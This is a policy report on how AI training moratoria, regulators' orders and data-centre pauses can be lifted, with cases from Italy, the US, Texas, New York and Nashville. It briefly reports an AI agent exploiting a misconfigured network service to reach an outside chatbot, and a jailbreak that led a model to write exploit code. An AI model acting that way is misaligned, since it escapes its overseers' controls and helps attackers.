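# How reversible AI training moratoria and criminal bans are once enacted

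## What it takes to reverse a legal restriction

A data protection authority can order a company to withdraw a chatbot, a legislature can suspend the development or use of an AI system for a year or make it a crime, and states can agree by treaty to prohibit it. How reversible each restriction is depends on who can end it, what they must do to end it, and what happens if they do nothing.

A moratorium is a legal suspension of an activity that those who enact it present as temporary. It may end on a set date, when a condition is met or by a later decision. A criminal ban makes an activity an offence for which the state can prosecute and punish a person. In law, a moratorium is not necessarily easier to reverse than a criminal ban. A legislature can repeal a criminal ban the year after passing it, and a moratorium without an end date can stay in force for decades.

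No country appears to have enacted a general halt to AI model training, so the evidence on how one might end comes from narrower AI measures, bills and treaty drafts, and older restrictions on other kinds of research and technology. In American debate, "AI moratorium" can also mean a proposed ban on state AI laws, which would restrict state legislators and give AI developers more freedom.

### Who can end each kind of restriction

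Lifting a restriction means ending it by any route, whether repeal (a later law ends it), expiry, withdrawal of an order, or a court ruling. US federal legal instruments can be ranked fairly clearly by how hard they are to undo, from those that one official can reverse to those that need broad agreement.

A regulator's order is usually the easiest to undo. It typically binds a named company or product, and the regulator that issued it can normally withdraw it without a vote by elected officials. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court described three checks on this kind of executive action: the terms of the authorising statute, review by the courts, and Congress's power to change or revoke that authority.

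An executive order is a directive by which the US president sets policy for the federal government. It stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* (2021), but any sitting president can normally revoke it at once by signing another. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice that employees did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush restored the requirement in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in January 2009. In January 2025 Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report to the government on their training.

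Congress can also cancel an executive order that rests on powers Congress delegated. In 1992 it canceled an order to set up a bank of human fetal tissue for research. The Congressional Research Service suggests that such cases may be rare because presidents can revoke orders they don't want without Congress, and can veto bills that would cancel orders they want to keep.

An agency rule, which applies to a whole class of people or companies, takes longer to remove. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, the agency must usually repeal a rule by the process it used to make it: publish a proposal, take public comments, and give reasons that will hold up if somebody sues.

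Repealing a federal statute takes another statute. *Chadha* concerned a law that let the Attorney General suspend a person's deportation but allowed either House of Congress to overturn that decision by its own vote. The Supreme Court struck down the one-House veto, reasoning that amending or repealing a law, like enacting one, requires passage by both Houses and presentation to the president, who can sign or veto it. Congress therefore could not let one House end a federal AI moratorium by its own vote. It could give the decision to an agency or set an end date. The Court named time limits on an agency's authority among the controls that Congress may use.

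Repealing a constitutional provision requires even wider agreement. An amendment to the US Constitution needs the approval of two-thirds of each house of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. The United States added a national prohibition of alcohol to its Constitution in 1919 and needed another amendment to repeal it in 1933.

Treaties are hard to rank by how difficult they are to reverse, because one country can often leave through a withdrawal clause, usually after a notice period, while the others stay bound. Leaving does not by itself repeal any statute the country passed to implement the treaty.

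Restrictions often combine several of these instruments. For example, a statute may give a regulator the power to suspend a product, and the regulator then issues a suspension order. The regulator can withdraw that order and still issue a new one the following month, because the statute remains in force. If the legislature repeals the statute, the order generally loses its legal basis too.

### Why a legislature cannot make a ban permanent

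Some proposals would prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across a broad range of tasks, until scientists agree that it is safe. That agreement would be a termination condition, meaning that the restriction ends entirely once it is met. A statute can include such a condition, but a later legislature can still repeal the whole statute before the condition is met.

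A legislature cannot bind its successors. Sanders (2021), in *State Con Law Case of the Week*, traces this rule to the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that "Acts of parliament derogatory from the power of subsequent parliaments bind not." Blackstone cited Cicero, who saw that repealing a law also repeals any clause in it that forbids repeal. American courts adopted the rule. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1853 that "No one legislature can, by its own act, disarm their successors", a passage quoted in *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) on the legal blog Point of Order. A legislature can therefore move a state's capital even if an earlier law named a town the "permanent capital". An opinion article in CT Mirror (2025), part of a series on the constitutionality of Connecticut's budget rules, argues that the rule applies to state legislatures and municipal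 councils as well as Congress.

*Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) argues against the rule that a legislature cannot bind its successors. It imagines a statute that bans bicycles in the park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. The voting requirement also covers itself, so that a later legislature could not repeal it by simple majority and then lift the ban the same way. If that works, a self-protecting statute is at least conceivable, and whether to allow one becomes a matter of policy. In favour of allowing it, Posner and Vermeule point out that a government able to bind itself can make promises that other people have reason to believe.

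Their essay proposes changing the law, though. They acknowledge that the Supreme Court treats it as an axiom that one legislature cannot bind a later one. They cite a case about an Ohio statute that "permanently established" Canfield as a county seat, in which the Court held the attempt at permanence invalid. Anyone drafting an AI ban today has to assume that a later majority can undo it.

Sanders calls the rule "mostly correct", and it has limits. A constitution can bind a legislature. Contracts can also create obligations that remain after a policy changes. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had breached its contracts with several financial institutions.

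A legislature that gives a ban an end date also cannot force its successor to let the ban expire. The successor can remove the date and keep the ban.

A legislature's power to repeal a restriction does not make repeal likely. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president must all agree, unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto, and most bills in the Senate need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Legal scholars call this soft entrenchment, meaning that a later majority is free to repeal the earlier law, but the law stays in force unless that majority can meet these requirements. The difficulty varies by jurisdiction. In Britain, a government with a firm majority in the House of Commons can usually get a repeal through. Amending an EU law normally requires a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents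 the member states' governments.

A government that cannot get a ban repealed may be able to make it ineffective while leaving it in law. Posner and Vermeule, using the example of a bicycle ban, suggest that the legislature could redefine "bicycle", tell the park police to concentrate on litter, give a tax reduction to anyone fined for cycling, or close the park and reopen it as a recreational area. A training compute limit caps the number of computing operations that a developer may use to train one AI model. A government could make such a limit ineffective by changing how inspectors count operations or by no longer paying the inspectors.

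### What happens if nobody acts

Because agreement is hard to reach, whether a restriction lasts depends heavily on what happens if no one with power over it acts. An ordinary statute stays in force, but one with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

Suppose a law forbids anyone to train an AI model above a certain size. Two years after it passes, the House wants to end the ban, the Senate wants to keep it, and neither gives way. If the law has no end date, the ban continues because the House cannot repeal it alone. With the same members holding the same opinions, the ban would lapse if the law had a two-year sunset clause, because the Senate cannot renew it alone.

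If the House, the Senate and the president each had an independent 50% chance of wanting the ban gone, and veto overrides are ignored, the chance of repeal would be (1/2)³, or 12.5%, because all three must want it. Under the sunset clause, the ban would survive only if all three wanted to keep it. That also has a 12.5% chance, so the ban would end with a probability of 87.5%. In practice, politicians do not decide independently, and party discipline narrows the gap. If the three always agreed, the ban would end half the time under either design.

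James Madison saw both the appeal and the drawbacks of time limits on laws. At the 1787 convention that drafted the US Constitution, delegates discussed how a presidential veto would affect repeals. Madison expected that in doubtful cases legislators would limit the duration of laws to "require renewal instead of repeal", a remark the Supreme Court quoted in *Chadha*. In a 1790 letter to Thomas Jefferson, which Posner and Vermeule quote, he warned that as laws approach their end "the most violent struggles ensue" between people who want to revive them and people who want something else. Posner and Vermeule regard the default, under which statutes last until someone repeals them, as a compromise between stability and flexibility that suits some subjects better than others.

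If a restriction has a termination condition, the wording of that condition determines whether the restriction stays or ends by default. Suppose a law prohibits large training runs until a scientific panel certifies that they are safe. If the panel never meets or cannot agree, the prohibition stays. If the prohibition instead expires after two years unless the panel finds that the runs are still dangerous, it ends when the panel reaches no decision. Politicians could call either law a moratorium, so the name doesn't reliably show how the restriction will end.

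### Lifting a restriction and resuming the activity

Three questions are easy to run together when people ask whether a restriction is reversible:

- Does anyone have the legal power to lift it?
- Will the people who hold that power use it?
- Can the activity resume afterwards?

Somebody nearly always has the legal power to repeal an ordinary statute. Whether they will use it is harder to predict, because that depends on elections and on who has come to rely on the restriction. Repealing a criminal ban also raises the question of whether prosecutors can still pursue offences committed before the repeal.

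Even after a restriction is repealed, the activity may be hard to resume. During a long halt, researchers may take up other work or move to countries without the restriction, and specialised computing equipment ages. Investors also have to consider that the restriction might return, because under the rule against binding successors, a government that repeals a ban cannot guarantee by statute that a later government will not reinstate it. A company deciding whether to build a data centre with a fifteen-year life would have reason to consider that risk.

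The three questions look very different when no law is involved. A pause is a temporary halt of any kind, including a voluntary one by a company. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, sets out the company's safety measures. According to a Japanese account of that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the cause was an AI agent that exploited a badly configured network service during a training task to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours.

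Ending OpenAI's pause needed no legal act. The company set its own condition for resuming and judged for itself when it had met it. It told the Associated Press that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Before restarting, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it barred internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The pause's start date also depends on OpenAI's account. Condon, writing at the time, placed the decision to halt around 25 September, five days after the date OpenAI later gave.

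The episode is weak evidence about how a legal halt would end. The same organisation imposed the pause, decided when to end it and wanted to resume work. The pause also lasted only eleven days, so staff had little time to leave for other jobs.

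## Regulators' orders lifted within weeks: ChatGPT in Italy and Claude in the United States

OpenAI could end its September 2026 pause whenever it judged itself ready. In two earlier cases, a government order led an AI company to take a product offline, and the company needed the government's agreement to bring it back. Italy's data protection authority issued the first order in March 2023, against OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the US Commerce Department issued the second in June 2026, against two of Anthropic's Claude models. Service returned after about four weeks in Italy and less than three in the United States.

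Both orders restricted access to finished models. Neither restricted training, so they are only indirect evidence of how a halt to training would end.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Italian authority, usually called the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing the data of users in Italy and opened an inquiry. Ten days earlier, a data breach had exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. The Italian news agency AGI reported in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) that the order would last until OpenAI complied with privacy law.

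The legal basis was Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. The Garante's president issued the order alone under an urgency procedure. The authority ratified it on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

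The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no legal basis for gathering personal data on a massive scale to train its algorithms, as La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia* (2023) reported. It also objected that ChatGPT gave some false information, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages although it meant the service for people over 13. It restated these points in its later decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024).

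The order took effect when OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to report what it had done to comply. OpenAI blocked users in Italy and told the authority it wanted to find a shared solution, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

On 11 April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do to get the restriction suspended. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data in training. It had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to that use and have false information about themselves corrected or deleted. It also had to change the legal basis it gave for training on users' data, and ask users their age before letting them in. The authority would suspend the restriction if OpenAI took the required measures by 30 April, according to its press release, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*. OpenAI had until the end of September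 to introduce a fuller age-verification system.

OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, after adding a privacy notice, a form for objecting to training on one's data, and an age check. The Garante kept its inquiry open. In a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced that December, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. The fine came more than a year and a half after ChatGPT returned to Italy, so lifting the restriction had not protected OpenAI from penalties for its earlier conduct.

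### The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak for Fable, a way of prompting the model that gets round its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

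The administration asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, according to Politico reporting cited by Kahn (2026) in *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government*. Politico also reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei he was making "a bad decision".

In a letter that Anthropic received on the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that "until further notice" it would need a licence to export either model to any destination or to give any foreign person access, wherever that person was (quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic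 models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained the same day that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Lawfare explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that a general rule requires. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations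 Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The order left American citizens free to use both models, but Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time. The restriction also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, even those working in the United States.

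Anthropic then held daily talks with the government. It sent security researchers to Washington and later put a co-founder, Tom Brown, and its head of policy, Sarah Heck, in charge of the negotiations. It maintained that the finding was minor because, in its tests, many weaker models, including competitors', could identify the same vulnerabilities. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests, and reported that this stopped the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also increased the number of harmless coding requests that were blocked.

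On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 US companies and government agencies, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos without a licence, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Everyone else still needed a licence, and Fable remained unavailable. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

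Four days later he lifted the rest. "The controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn," he wrote in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos took longer. When Anthropic announced the withdrawal, only a set of US organisations had regained access to Mythos, and the company was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners at home and abroad.

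### What Anthropic promised in return

Lutnick listed the company's commitments in his letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw and described in a report carried as The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for security risks in the models and address them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
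- inform the government of malicious activity

The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The first condition is broad enough that the department could reimpose the requirement even if Anthropic kept all its commitments.

Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. It would give government testers access, before broad release, to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. It would also share new safeguards for independent testing, set up teams to work on government priorities, and provide computing power for government research. Some of this extended work the company was already doing with federal agencies.

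*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a return to the status quo. That is roughly right for customers, who got the products back, but less so for Anthropic, which had taken on additional commitments and still faced the threat of restrictions. Kessler made that threat plain when a member of Congress asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

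It is unclear whether the law gives the bureau this power. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a model counts as a release. Users receive answers to their prompts but never see the source code or the weights (the numerical parameters that a model learns in training). The bureau has also previously classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. But Commerce might argue that access does give away the technology, because a foreign laboratory could put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own system on the answers. Legion Legaltech, a company, sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, leaving the legal question unresolved.

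### Why both orders ended quickly

As is usual with regulators' orders, neither reversal needed a vote. The Garante could suspend its own order, and Lutnick could cancel his letter by writing another. Each regulator was dealing with a single company, so it could negotiate terms directly instead of writing conditions to suit a whole industry.

The complaints were also fixable, since a company can write a privacy notice or train a classifier in a few weeks. Anthropic could not have met a demand for a model that nobody could jailbreak. It argued on 12 June that perfect resistance does not appear possible for any developer at present. The order therefore ended quickly only because Commerce accepted better safeguards and promises of cooperation. A law that banned training until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe would set a condition much harder to meet.

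It is unclear how much the technical fix mattered in Washington. Lutnick referred to his bureau's evaluation of the risks that the models "now presented", which suggests that the new safeguards influenced the decision. But more than 100 cybersecurity experts had also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and Kahn thinks the government's objections were as much about politics as about technical risk. Anthropic had already fought the Pentagon that year over limits on military use of its models. If Kahn is right, a company on better terms with the administration might have got the order lifted sooner, or never received it.

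Neither order had an end date. Each would have stayed in force by default if OpenAI had ignored the Garante's list, or if Anthropic and the Commerce Department had stopped talking. The orders ended quickly because both sides wanted them to. The companies wanted their customers back, and the Commerce Department was eager to show that it could protect security without holding back American AI. Its spokesman, Benno Kass, told Semafor that the department had done the work "in just two weeks".

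The Garante made its conditions much clearer than the US government did. From 11 April 2023 OpenAI had a published list of conditions and a deadline, and any other chatbot developer could read the list and prepare. Anthropic had to work out in private talks what would satisfy the US government. Even after the partial release, Axios reported that it was unclear how the company had addressed the original concerns.

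Resuming service was easy because the models already existed. Anthropic had Fable running again the day after the withdrawal. The Italian order came closer to affecting training, since one of the Garante's complaints was about the personal data OpenAI had collected to train its models. But the authority didn't limit the size or number of models OpenAI could train, and the company could keep developing them. Lutnick's letter didn't limit training either, although it barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using the two models. After a real training halt, a developer would have to restart unfinished work and would have no finished product to restore.

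### The cost of speed

The partial release of 26 June drew the sharpest criticism. Commerce had decided which organisations were "trusted" enough to use Mythos without making clear to outsiders how it chose them. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, wrote the next day that it was unclear which companies the government would select. Reuters reported widespread criticism of the choice as unfair and opaque. An approved company could use what Anthropic described as its strongest cybersecurity model, while a competitor without approval could not and had no published test to pass. European officials and other US allies told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington.

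On the same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved customers. It described the arrangement as voluntary. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warnings that such a system, with no published criteria and no appeal, lets officials decide who may enter a market and leaves those they exclude without legal recourse. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said it had "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power".

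Businesses also objected to the unpredictability. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes Mark Pincus, an investor in OpenAI and Anthropic who supports clear regulation, as saying that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Bove raises the same problem for Anthropic's planned stock market listing, since investors had to allow for the government possibly turning the models off again.

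Kessler defended the process before the House committee. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call", and he did not accept that more regulation would mean more national security. There is a case for imposing an order quickly if a model is dangerous, because a public comment period could leave it available for months, but the need for speed doesn't explain why the government should keep its criteria for lifting a restriction private.

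Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Officials would probably have taken longer to lift the restriction under such a process, since they would have had to apply published criteria and give reasons. Anthropic would also have known from the first day what it had to fix, and the organisations left off the list would have known why.

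## Moratoria on AI data centres: Texas, New York, Nashville and a bill in Congress

A moratorium on data centres acts earlier than the orders against ChatGPT and Claude, which took finished models away from users. It pauses development of the buildings full of specialised computers where companies train and run AI models. In 2026 the governors of Texas and New York suspended approvals for new data centres, and so did many cities and counties. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August at least one local government in most US states had moved to pause construction. Officials mostly wanted time to write development standards.

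These measures are the closest thing to an enacted moratorium on AI training capacity, but the resemblance is loose. None of them forbids training, and a developer can keep using its existing computers or build in another state. The officials behind them talked mainly about electricity bills, water and farmland, and much less about dangerous AI. Still, the measures are legal suspensions of an activity in which companies have billions of dollars at stake, and some have already ended.

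### Texas: the governor restarts permits

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott wrote to the Public Utility Commission of Texas, which regulates electricity, and to ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid. He told them to audit every data centre seeking a grid connection before any project moved forward. He also asked for details of each project's tax breaks, water use, owners and effects on neighbours. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), ERCOT had requests for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid had ever met, and data centres accounted for about 90% of the new requests.

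Government Technology noted that the announcement gave no timeline for the audit. The law firm Jones Day titled its client note *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026). ERCOT responded to the announcement by withholding notices about large projects that it was due to send to utilities by 7 August. Another law firm, Troutman Pepper Locke, advised clients who had arranged loans or land purchases around that date to check their contracts. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, welcomed the scrutiny but told The Texas Tribune that the directive was "all hat and no cattle" without legislation.

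On 21 September Abbott extended the halt to environmental permits. He told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues permits for air pollution and for stormwater runoff from building sites, to wait until ERCOT "completes its review". The halt would end at that point, but it was unclear from the wording whether ERCOT had to publish findings or only finish collecting data.

Texas did not fully carry out its environmental halt in the first weeks. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two campaign groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker, found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott's order. An automated system had kept issuing construction permits for a month, according to *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (Hawking, 2026). The commission suspended the permits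 of 17 data centres that had used the system. It then shut down its electronic filing system and required paper applications so that staff could review each one.

Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals paused. Ten days later his office told the environmental commission that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centres affect communities. The commission then resumed its normal reviews, ending a halt on environmental permits that had lasted less than eight weeks.

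ERCOT had probably not completed its review by then. *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a Texas Tribune story carried by The Gilmer Mirror, reports that ERCOT had answers from 93% of 465 projects on 5 November. ERCOT considered this enough for a "statistically meaningful analysis" in its final report, but did not plan to deliver the full findings until 10 December. Permits restarted almost four weeks before regulators were due to see the results. Public Citizen called on the environmental commissioners to resign, complaining that they had not explained how the findings would affect their permit decisions.

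Hinojosa's campaign website had called the moratorium "a scam" and predicted that Abbott would lift it straight after the election. The timing fits that prediction, but ERCOT's progress could also explain it, since most of the data had come in by early November. Either way, lifting the halt was easy because Abbott had written the condition and could also announce that ERCOT had met it. He didn't need the legislature, and nobody had to certify that the review was complete.

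Approvals resumed within days. Among the first was a $24 billion SpaceX data centre in the Rio Grande valley, with its own 35-turbine gas-fired power plant producing about 750 megawatts. Hinojosa takes office in January 2027, which gives developers about two months to obtain permits before she can stop new ones. Hawking calls this a "free-for-all". Revoking a permit is usually harder for a state than refusing one, so approvals granted in those two months may survive her moratorium.

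How long Hinojosa's promised moratorium would last also depends on its wording. Her website described a moratorium lasting "until the legislature can meet to put in place real protections", while the Tribune reported that she vowed to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws. The Texas legislature's regular session starts in January of odd-numbered years, so it will meet soon after she takes over. If it passes nothing, the moratorium could arguably end under the first wording, but under the second it would continue until she lifted it.

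### New York: an order that runs for a year

In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill with a 12-month freeze on permits for data centres (Dalban, 2026, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). NY Renews (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, calls it the Responsible Data Center Development Act. Governor Kathy Hochul decided to act on her own instead (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*), and she signed Executive Order No. 62 on 14 July.

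The order covers data centres that "consume or can consume" 50 megawatts or more (Linklaters, *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*). It took effect on signing. While it lasts, the state's environmental department will not issue discretionary permits for these projects unless it had already deemed the application complete (SiliconANGLE, *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium*, 2026). In May the state's grid operator had a queue of nearly 12 gigawatts of data-centre requests, more than 8 gigawatts of which had arrived in 2025.

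The order does not block projects under 50 megawatts. DataBank wants to add 15 megawatts to a site in Orangetown, and its lawyer told the Rockland County Business Journal that the two phases together would stay below that threshold. The local planning board still voted unanimously to require a deeper environmental review of the expansion. A company could in principle split its computing among several sites below the threshold, although training one very large model across distant sites is technically harder.

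Hochul's order pauses permits for "up to one year" while the state writes a regulatory framework, including an environmental impact statement that would set consistent standards for companies, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). The governor can therefore end the pause early. If nobody acts, it expires in July 2027 even if the framework isn't ready, and the department can again issue permits under the rules then in force. In Texas, by contrast, the halt would have continued until somebody announced that the review was over.

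It is too early to know whether the pause will end on time, but Lexington, Kentucky, extended its own. On 9 June 2026 the city's council unanimously halted data-centre development until 31 October so that planners could write zoning rules, according to LexingtonKY.news' *Council temporarily halts data center development in Fayette County*. On 8 October, according to the City of Lexington's *Data Centers in Lexington*, the council extended the halt to October 2027, which lengthened it from under five months to more than sixteen.

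An end date is weaker protection against a prolonged moratorium when one council or official can renew it than in Congress, where either chamber could block a renewal. A city council can renew a moratorium by voting again, and the members who wanted it a few months earlier are usually still in office. In New York, a single official could issue a new order.

If Governor Hochul signs the legislature's bill, she will not be able to end its moratorium by herself, whereas she can revoke her own order at any time. *New York Enacts Nation’s First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (The New York Times, 2026) describes the bill's moratorium as "farther-reaching" than the order. In September the bill was one of more than 750 passed that session, many of which still awaited the governor's decision (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). On 2 December it was still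 making its way to Hochul's desk, and lawmakers held a rally for it (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). If she does not sign it, her order will be the state's only moratorium.

Other governors have avoided that commitment too. *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills by July 2026 and that no governor had signed one. Developers were still worried. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in the article, said the industry feared the precedent more than it feared New York itself.

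### Nashville: temporary pause, permanent rules

Nashville's mayor could not have imposed a moratorium alone, as Hochul did. Tennessee law allows a local moratorium only through an ordinance that the planning commission reviews and the local legislative body approves, as Metro Nashville explained in its Executive Order 59. The order therefore supported quick consideration of a moratorium by the Metro Council, the city's legislature, but did not impose one.

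Nashville's council was already considering a pause on permits and a set of zoning rules. City records reproduced in The Pamphleteer's *BL2026-1448* (2026) show that the pause passed its first reading by 26 votes to 1 on 9 June. Residents were angry about a data centre planned near the Nashville Zoo and another on the campus of Fisk University. The Nashville Scene reported that the council unanimously approved both measures on 21 July, with the pause to last until 1 December.

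Under an early draft, the pause would have lasted until 1 November 2026 or until new data-centre regulations took effect, council member Cortese said in an email to residents. Zoning rules passed on the same night as the moratorium could then have ended it almost immediately. The council amended the moratorium at its final vote, according to NewsChannel 5's *Metro Council passes data center restrictions, moratorium amid Nashville Zoo concerns*, and the pause continued after the rules passed. Courtney Johnston, who sponsored the moratorium, said this gave the council "time to do the good work of refining this policy", WPLN's *Nashville passes first regulations on data centers* reported.

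The zoning rules have no end date. BTW Media lists their main terms:

- No data centre may exceed 500,000 square feet.
- A smaller one needs a special exception and a public hearing.
- New sites must generally be in heavy-industrial areas, half a mile from homes, schools and parks.
- Operators must use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water, and face limits on running gas turbines on site.

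Nashville's moratorium expired as planned on 1 December because the council had not voted to renew it, although the sponsor's refinements were unfinished. Community groups had asked for an extension because they were still worried about enforcement and the environment, according to Focal News' *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Expires as Council Advances Decommissioning Bill* (2026). Akers's *Council advances retirement incentives, data center regulations* reports that the council advanced a bill that same day to make operators plan for dismantling their facilities, and that it will return to the bill in February.

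Nashville's moratorium has expired and small data centres can apply again, subject to the new conditions, but the zoning code now forbids very large AI campuses outright. Before the summer, a developer could have applied to build one under zoning categories written for other kinds of building. A data centre proposed in western New York would cover 2.2 million square feet, according to Orleans Hub's *NY puts one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers* (2026), which is more than four times Nashville's limit.

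DC Blox, which bought the land next to the zoo, argues that the new rules do not apply to it. It claims vested rights, meaning that its project had gone far enough under the old rules to be finished under them. Hearings in a federal court and a zoning appeal on whether it could build under the old rules were due in the first week of December, according to Focal News' *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026). A law that replaced a national training moratorium could lead to similar claims from companies that had started projects before the halt.

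### Local pauses that became permanent bans

Some local governments went from a pause to a ban. Versailles, the seat of Woodford County, Kentucky, passed a temporary moratorium in the summer of 2026. Its mayor, Laura Dake, said it was simply meant to stop any development "that we didn't know about". By mid-September Versailles, the neighbouring city of Midway and the county had all banned data centres, according to LEX 18's *Woodford County moves to ban data centers, citing farmland preservation*.

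The county never had a moratorium. James Kay, the county's elected head, said that its governing body, the fiscal court, chose a permanent ban after hearing universal opposition from residents (Niemeyer, 2026, *A Kentucky county becomes first in state to permanently ban data center*). No developer had proposed a specific project there, so the ban was easy to pass and no local applicant had an obvious reason to campaign for repeal.

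"Permanent" here means the ordinance has no end date. Kay said that if data centres became cleaner and less intrusive, the community could "come back and look at changing its rules".

Monterey Park, a city in Los Angeles County, made its ban harder to undo. It had a moratorium from late January 2026, and its council then banned data centres by ordinance, according to Governing. On 2 June voters approved a further ban, Measure NDC, by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Because voters passed this ban, it stays in force until they end it, and a future council cannot repeal it as it could an earlier council's ordinance.

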